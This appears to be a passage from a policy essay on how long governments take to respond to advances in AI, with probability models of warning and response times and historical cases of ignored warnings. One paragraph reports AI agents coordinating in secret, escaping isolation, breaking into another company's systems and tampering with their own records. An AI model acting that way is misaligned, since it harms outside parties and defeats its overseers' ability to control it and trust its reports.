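The order came quickly, but it was not clearly well founded. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that officials had described only one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that argument, but the government did not publish evidence against it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that the administration had already told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and that some observers saw the June order as further punishment.

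On 26 June the department exempted some trusted organisations from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew them. In the meantime, DW reported, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. The request had much the same effect as the formal order, without a legal dispute.

### Three days to assess, many years to replace

In November 2026 Anthropic found a new line of attack on lattice cryptography, which hides information in problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments want to use it because future quantum computers could break most of the public-key encryption now in use. Anthropic published its results on 30 November, and three days later the American standards agency, NIST (2026), announced that it had assessed them and remained confident in its standards.

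Anthropic had already given the results to several cryptographers on 16 November, which let them publish a review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), on the same day that the company published. If NIST also had the results from 16 November, its assessment took 17 days instead of three. Either would be quick for mathematics this difficult.

The reviewers found that the attack needs far more computing than the best earlier attacks on the codes in NIST's standards, which were already impractical. The attack still matters because it means that making the codes larger would increase their security against a quantum computer much more slowly than experts had believed. The reviewers expect someone to improve the attack, but they don't know whether improvements will ever threaten the codes that people use. They advised continuing the move to the new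 standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems.

That move began long before the discovery. NIST asked cryptographers for new designs in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. A draft plan that the blogger Muffett pointed to would retire one widely used older type of encryption by 2035, 19 years after NIST's first request.

The work is slow because encryption is built into programs, network protocols and hardware, and NIST has described significant challenges in getting them to accept new algorithms. It also has to start early, because attackers can copy encrypted files today and read them once they have a machine that can break the encryption. If a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and replacing its encryption takes eight, the hospital has to start 18 years before such a machine exists. A NIST official interviewed in AIwire's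 *NIST Q&A* (2024) put the necessary lead time at 10 to 15 years.

If the attack had been practical, a three-day assessment would have protected almost nobody. The panel's more useful proposals would shorten the part of the response that takes years. One was to combine codes based on different mathematics, and the other was to build systems so that engineers can replace a broken code quickly.

The American government separately urged organisations to speed up the switch, and on 2 December eight companies backed the guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The companies include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run much of the infrastructure that has to change, so their support matters more than most joint statements do.

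### A cap, an investigation and a channel

arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators blamed AI for many thin papers. The server's managers needed nobody's permission to set a limit, but they waited about two years from the start of the rise. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. They might have risen further without the cap, and one month is too short to judge its effect.

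The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also had the authority it needed, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. It used that authority in the summer of 2026 to open an investigation into AI companies. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Companies under investigation have to hand over documents, and officials may learn something from them that they would otherwise miss. But the companies can keep building models as before until the commission orders them to change or they decide to.

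The diplomatic response is at an even earlier stage. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. That was 46 months after ChatGPT and five months after Mythos Preview. In November the two presidents discussed AI again, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. A working channel could cut the recognition lag in an emergency, because one government could warn the other within hours. The channel would not limit anyone's models, and a treaty that did is probably years away if negotiations move at their usual pace.

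### Do standing powers explain the fast cases?

The LessWrong post concludes that existing legal infrastructure determines how fast governments respond. The table orders the responses by speed and shows what each required.

| Response | Clock starts at | Time | What people had to do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury meeting with banks | Mythos Preview | Same day | Nothing |
| NIST's assessment | Lattice results | 3 days | Nothing |
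| US export order | Fable 5 | 3 days | Anthropic withdrew two models |
| Bank of England group's statement | Mythos Preview | 15 days | Nothing |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 56 days | Nothing, since reviews are voluntary |
| CISA directive | Mythos Preview | 64 days | Federal agencies must fix the worst flaws in three days |
| Italy's ban | ChatGPT | 120 days | OpenAI blocked Italian users |
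| China's generative AI rules | ChatGPT | 258 days | Companies must file and pass an assessment before launch |
| arXiv's cap | Start of the rise in submissions | About 2 years | Authors may submit two papers a month |
| First EU duties on general-purpose models | ChatGPT | 32 months | Developers must document their models |
| California's law on frontier models | ChatGPT | 37 months | Developers must publish safety plans |

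Four of the five fastest responses required nothing of anyone, so a ranking that mixed statements with orders would mostly measure how quickly institutions issue statements. Among the binding measures, every institution that acted within two and a half years already had the authority to do so, and the two responses that needed a new statute came last. The trading halts of 2010, which the American securities regulator extended within 35 days, fit this pattern.

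But the table includes only cases where an institution acted, so it leaves out powers that went unused. All 27 European Union countries have a privacy regulator that enforces the same law, but only Italy's ordered ChatGPT offline. The others may have decided that a ban would be excessive, rather than failed to act in time. An institution's existing powers therefore determine how fast it could respond, but they are a much weaker guide to whether it will.

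Control over the technology can matter more than legal authority. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any government had told it to, which it could do because it owned the model. Something similar happened in protein design. Companies that make DNA to order check each order against a database of known dangers. The LessWrong post describes how researchers used an AI tool to write thousands of disguised versions of known toxins, and some screening software caught as few as 23% of them. The researchers and companies fixed the software together, raising detection to as much as 97%. According to the post, the field had almost no binding rules, so a company could also choose not to act.

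Codes of conduct are much weaker evidence of voluntary action. The post cites a worldwide count of 634 AI guidelines and similar programmes, of which only 30% publicly mention any means of enforcing or implementing them. It also cites an experiment in which telling students and professional developers to consider a code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions, though with 168 participants the experiment could have missed a small effect.

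The export order is the hardest case for the claim about standing powers because it is unclear whether the Commerce Department had the power it used. The department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies. But according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. If a court ever rules that the department lacked this power, the department will have to wait for Congress to grant it, and an order like the one that took three days in June 2026 could take years.

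## What range of warning times to plan for

A government preparing for a new AI capability does not know how much warning it will get and can only roughly guess how long its response will take. Rough guesses at both are still enough to estimate the chance of responding too late and to compare ways of lowering it.

### The chance of being late

An institution is late if its response time is longer than its warning time. Both times are usually moderate but occasionally very long, and they can't be negative, so a lognormal distribution suits them. A time is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the spread is the standard deviation of that logarithm. With a spread of 1, about two thirds of cases fall between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. The middle half of the American workplace safety standards took between about four and eleven years, which corresponds to a spread of roughly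 0.75.

If the two times are independent, the difference between their logarithms also follows a bell curve, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The institution is late whenever the logarithm of its response time is the larger one, which gives:

chance of being late = Φ((ln *r* − ln *w*) / √(*a*² + *b*²))

Here *r* is the median response time, *w* is the median warning time, and *a* and *b* are the spreads of the response and warning times. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

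Suppose, for illustration, that the median warning is three years and a legislature's median response is four years, both with a spread of 1. The difference between the logarithms is 0.288, and dividing by √2 gives 0.203, so the legislature's chance of being late is Φ(0.203), or 58%. An agency with standing power and a median response of six months would be late about 10% of the time. Because the formula depends on the ratio of the medians, either halving the legislature's median response time or doubling the median warning time would lower its chance of being late to 39%.

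We now add a 20% chance of an abrupt takeoff with a median warning of six months. Davidson and Houlden give the same probability that automated research will compress ten years of progress into one, but their estimate assumes that such research has already begun.

| Median response time | Late with ordinary progress | Late in an abrupt takeoff | Late overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 80% | 98% | 84% |
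| 4 years | 58% | 93% | 65% |
| 1 year | 22% | 69% | 31% |
| 6 months | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 1 month | 0.6% | 10% | 2.5% |

The possibility of an abrupt takeoff hardly changes the outlook for treaty negotiators, who would usually be late anyway, but it nearly doubles the risk for the six-month agency. An abrupt takeoff has a probability of one in five, yet it now accounts for more than half of that agency's total risk. In general, abrupt progress accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk for faster institutions.

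The median warning time is a poor planning target. A plan that reliably takes two years fails in 34% of ordinary cases, even though the median warning is three years. One ordinary case in ten gives less than ten months of warning, and with the abrupt takeoff included, one in ten gives less than five months. One case in ten gives more than nine and a half years. On these assumptions, the range to plan for runs from about five months to nine and a half years. Nearly all the decisions that matter concern the lower half of that range, because an institution that needs four years to react gains nothing from having nine.

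The spread matters too. If both spreads were 0.5 instead of 1, the six-month agency would be late in under 1% of ordinary cases.

### Published estimates for AI

Nobody appears to have published a probability distribution for AI warning times, only individual forecasts. For example, the British cyber agency forecast two years for AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, less than two years after their paper appeared.

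Hacking is the case with the best-established dates so far. The warning lasted five to ten months, depending on which model counts as the first signal. If the median warning were ten months and the spreads stayed the same, the legislature would be late 87% of the time and the six-month agency 36%. One case can't establish a median, and hacking may be unusually quick because attackers don't need a laboratory or a factory. But for the misuse of software, assuming three years of warning looks optimistic.

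*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public institutions adopt arrangements that stay usable whether AI progress slows down, continues at its current pace or speeds up substantially. It does not predict which of these will happen. This is sensible advice, and it rules out plans that work only if a ministry has three years to react.

### When warning and response affect each other

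Warning and response times may not be independent. If their logarithms have a correlation of ρ, the expression under the root becomes *a*² + *b*² − 2ρ*ab*. With a correlation of 0.5, short warnings tend to come with quick responses, and the six-month agency's chance of being late in ordinary cases falls from 10% to 4%. With a correlation of −0.5, it rises to 15%. The legislature's chance stays between 57% and 61% because its median warning and response times are close together.

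The right sign depends on the hazard. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence in computer security to speed up together, since AI can help with both. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. So AI could shorten the warning of a biological threat much more than the response to it. Secrecy is worse because it shortens the warning and lengthens the response, as it did with the atomic bomb.

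A small disaster may make governments hurry, as people often hope, but this helps only if the worst harm comes long enough afterward. Suppose the legislature's median response time falls to six months, counted from the small disaster. The chance that the legislature acts too late is then 24% if the worst harm follows a year after the small disaster, and 96% if it follows after a month.

A frightening accident could also lead developers to speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which nearly all the benefit goes to the winner, and a catastrophe costs the leader and the follower the same amount. An accident makes both expect a higher cost, but because that cost is the same whoever leads, it cancels out of the comparison and the incentive to go first remains. A developer that trusts its own system more than its rival's may even speed up. The exception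 is an accident severe enough that governments change the incentives, for instance by making developers liable for harm. People who hope an accident would slow the race are counting on this exception, so the disagreement is about how governments would behave. Sputnik is a discouraging precedent, since the American government reacted mainly by speeding up its own programmes.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

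Response time includes the recognition lag, so disbelief delays the response. If officials spend an extra year doubting the signal, the six-month agency's chance of being late in ordinary cases rises from 10% to 29%, and the legislature's rises from 58% to 67%. If they instead miss the signal completely in 30% of cases, those chances rise to 37% and 71%. The increase is larger for fast institutions because they otherwise had a good chance of being on time.

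Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that disbelief that AGI is near will last almost until it arrives. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving no longer embarrassing, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

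Yudkowsky expects AI to give only ambiguous warning signs, because any impressive result can be taken to show that the task was easier than people thought. Experts are a poor guide to timing because they judge how far off an advance is by how hard the work feels with their present tools. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These examples are selective, and Yudkowsky concedes that other people said "fifty years" and were right, but his point is that both groups felt equally sure.

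The events of 2026 support about half of this. American officials met the heads of the banks on the day Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do. A named company had described a specific danger, so officials could react without embarrassment. Something like a fire alarm can therefore exist for a single hazard. People have responded to signs of a general acceleration more as Yudkowsky predicted. Analysts have offered an ordinary explanation for each of the year's main signs, such as OpenAI's backlog of research or Anthropic's late start on reinforcement learning, and some of those explanations may be correct.

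Intelligence agencies have studied ignored warnings for much longer. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes a four-step chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken. An agency has to collect the evidence, analysts have to interpret it correctly, leaders have to decide to act, and the action has to be the right one. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four work 41% of the time. Even at 90% a step, the chain fails in about a third of cases.

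Before the war of October 1973, Israel counted on 48 hours of clear warning of an Egyptian attack, enough to call up its reserves. Its intelligence officers believed Egypt would not attack without long-range air power and enough Scud missiles, an informal checklist known as "the Concept", so they watched Egyptian airfields. But Egypt planned a ground attack, and it had held exercises near the border every year since the late 1960s, so the troop movements looked routine. Israel's leaders ordered only a partial call-up, on the morning of the attack. Israeli intelligence also obtained a plan for the Hamas attack of October 2023, but officers dismissed it as "totally imaginative" 14 months before the attack.

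Governments can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, but Germany and France did not believe that Putin was serious. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) therefore grades warnings separately on the quality of the analysis, whether it reached the right people, and whether those people were willing to listen. Hiring more analysts improves only the first of these.

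Histories of ignored warnings probably make leaders look more negligent than they were. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, concluded that research on preventing conflicts had counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most analysts had hedged or buried their warnings, or had not clearly labelled them as warnings. This is partly good news, since it is easier to write clearer warnings than to change leaders' characters. But a clear warning is not enough if nobody knows what to do next. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* finds that even robust early-warning systems for conflict rarely lead to timely political action, and that their designers seldom connect them to specific measures.

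Copple advises planners to stop writing plans that begin with an unmistakable signal. In one planning session Copple attended, American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what such a signal would be and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

### Ways to gain time

Standing powers have the best record of speeding up binding measures, but governments need staff, equipment and agreements to use them, and may have few of those ready. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, listed 65 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a deployed model. They rated 13 of these against scenarios involving hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and seizures of power. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not do what was needed in time without preparing first.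 Existing institutions looked most useful against hacking and biological threats.

Mengesha and colleagues did these ratings themselves, with at most two raters for each item, and they don't hold the results strongly. Even so, it deserves a follow-up that some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them. If a government has an independent 95% chance of getting each of 12 things right, it has only a 54% chance of getting them all right.

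Agreeing on a trigger in advance removes some of the arguing. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer or government decides now what it will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, without having to predict when that will happen. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a version from the analyst Holden Karnofsky, in which a developer would shut down a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

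The best evidence on triggers comes from the 2010 stock market crash. The automatic pause in futures trading helped, but the market didn't fall far enough to trigger the market-wide halt. The Israeli checklist of 1973 was worse than having none, because people felt reassured while its conditions were unmet.

Triggers for AI are harder to design than triggers for share prices. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Thresholds also become outdated. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold doesn't count.

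Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic tripwires suit AI. Models have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They prefer triggers that prompt officials to reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. A similar measure at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so a committee that meets once a year could miss the whole rise.

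A review trigger is easier to agree on than an automatic one, but the decision, which is the slowest stage, still comes after the signal. It makes sense to reserve automatic triggers for steps that require few resources and are easy to reverse, such as a week of extra testing.

Incident reporting and outside evaluators give governments more warning by letting them see what companies see. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal AI agents were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A regulator that learns of such an event within a week gets a much earlier warning than one that waits for a serious attack by criminals.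 But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report. Chan and colleagues also give no evidence that better reporting would speed up a government's response, and reporting itself can be slow to start, as it has been under the American law on cyber incidents.

Evaluators inside AI laboratories have precedents in the inspectors that American nuclear and banking regulators place inside the firms they oversee, and in American mine inspectors, whose findings help officials write standards. The main example in AI is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted but still revealed an acceleration that outsiders could not have established themselves.

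Suppose early access lets evaluators raise the median warning by three months. In the ordinary case, this barely helps the agency that needs six months to act, whose chance of being late falls from 10% to 9%. In the abrupt case, that chance falls from 50% to 39%. Early access therefore helps most when an institution can already act quickly and public signals would come too late.

Rehearsals have a mixed record. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so training might also make them react to less obvious signals. This is plausible, but the American navy had rehearsed for an attack on Pearl Harbor, and an officer still dismissed the radar warning. According to Copple, the navy's war games started with a Japanese carrier attack on the base, and an admiral had warned of such an attack in December 1940. On the morning of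 the attack, radar operators saw the aircraft about an hour before the bombing and telephoned the officer, who told them to disregard what they saw.

Preparing for one scenario can also leave a government unready for a similar one. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend looking for abilities that help in many scenarios. In their pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies they compared.

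*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists early-warning systems and emergency plans for AI among its open research questions. The evidence supports calling them open, since only standing powers and automatic market halts have a record of speeding up responses, and only in a small number of cases.

### The case for waiting

The strongest argument against planning for short warnings comes from finance. A company that can build a factory now or decide next year holds a "real option", which is valuable because the company may learn something before it decides. Rinehart (2025) applies this to regulators in *The Value of Waiting*. A regulator that acts today gives up the chance to act later with better information, so a new rule's benefits must exceed its costs by at least the value of waiting. Rinehart adds that the United States has some protection while it waits, because it already has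 more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection law and the power to recall products.

Dickinson goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that new technologies rarely need new statutes. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and courts can adapt general law case by case. Early statutes tend to favour big companies that can afford to comply. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Procedure then makes a bad rule hard to correct, as with the decades-old American workplace standards.

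These are good arguments about harms that courts can remedy, but a court acts after somebody has suffered a loss, and it needs a defendant who can pay. Rinehart also accepts that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. If so, the case for waiting is also a case for funding reporting and evaluators now, because a regulator who waits needs to know when to act.

False alarms are the other drawback. Suppose evaluators test 100 new models, of which five are dangerous. The tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. On average they flag 14 models, and about two thirds of those are harmless. If every flag leads to a ban, companies will lose a lot of money needlessly, and officials will learn to ignore the tests, as Israeli analysts learned to ignore Egypt's yearly exercises. Starting with less drastic measures reduces both problems, and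 so does running a second test before doing anything expensive.

Excessive rules can last for decades. In 1973 the American government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes the shortfall to regulation that kept tightening until new plants were uneconomical, but argues that the result was far from a catastrophe because the economy kept growing and other industries kept innovating. A country can survive stopping a technology for a generation, but doing so is expensive, and a government that does it by mistake may not notice for forty years.

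### Whether the damage can be undone

The invented example below compares three policies for a danger that has a one in ten chance of being real. Restricting the technology costs 10 units. A government that waits will eventually learn whether the danger is real, but if it is, the government suffers the damage and then has to impose the restriction anyway. Preparation costs 2 units and prevents four fifths of the damage. The chance of responding too late falls by about the same fraction when the median response time drops from four years to six months.

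| Policy | Expected cost if the damage would be 20 | If 200 | If 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 3 | 21 | 101 |
| Prepare, then wait | 3.4 | 7 | 23 |

Waiting costs the least when the damage is small, preparing when it is moderate, and restricting now when it is enormous. Repairable damage counts only as the cost of the repair plus the losses in the meantime, so it usually belongs in the first column or two, while permanent damage can belong in the last.

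Whether the government can undo its own rule matters just as much. If the restriction expires after a false alarm and so costs 2 units instead of 10, the expected cost of restricting now falls to 2.8, which is lower than that of the other policies in every column. An expiry date is therefore very valuable, provided that legislators let the rule expire.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) uses option value to argue for acting early, and asks which developments would take away a government's ability to restrain AI later. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. The table gives some of Barnett's classifications.

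| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' political influence | Society's dependence on AI | More efficient training methods |
| States refusing international inspections | Loss of track of existing AI chips | Development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Ways to deceive hardware monitoring | Training spread over many small sites | Release of autonomous AI models |

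The last column follows from how people build and run models. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but the finished model can run on a few. Its weights fit on an ordinary storage drive, so once rivals know the model exists, a government can't prove to them that it has deleted every copy.

Rinehart and Barnett both want to keep options open, but they disagree about which choice closes them. A bad statute is hard to repeal, but published weights are impossible to recall, so Barnett is right on that narrow comparison. That alone does not mean governments should now adopt Barnett's whole proposed system, which would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research. Tracking chips and building the means to inspect them is a much smaller commitment than stopping large training runs, and it preserves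 most of the same option. But it also gives a future government powers that it could abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed scheme could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

The warning time to plan for therefore depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on the shorter of the plausible timelines and acting when a dangerous ability first appears in a test, before the model is on sale. On the illustrative figures, that means being able to respond within about five months to a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Governments can wait for employment and wages to change before adjusting policies on jobs and training, because those changes usually take years and a late payment still helps. But they have to set up the payment system beforehand, since changes to unemployment insurance can take years to legislate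 and implement.

Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's national security risk assessment looks only two years ahead and leaves out risks with a yearly probability below one in 100,000. If response times have a median of four years and a spread of 1, 76% of responses take longer than two years. An official who waits for a danger to appear in the assessment will therefore usually start too late if the response needs new legislation.
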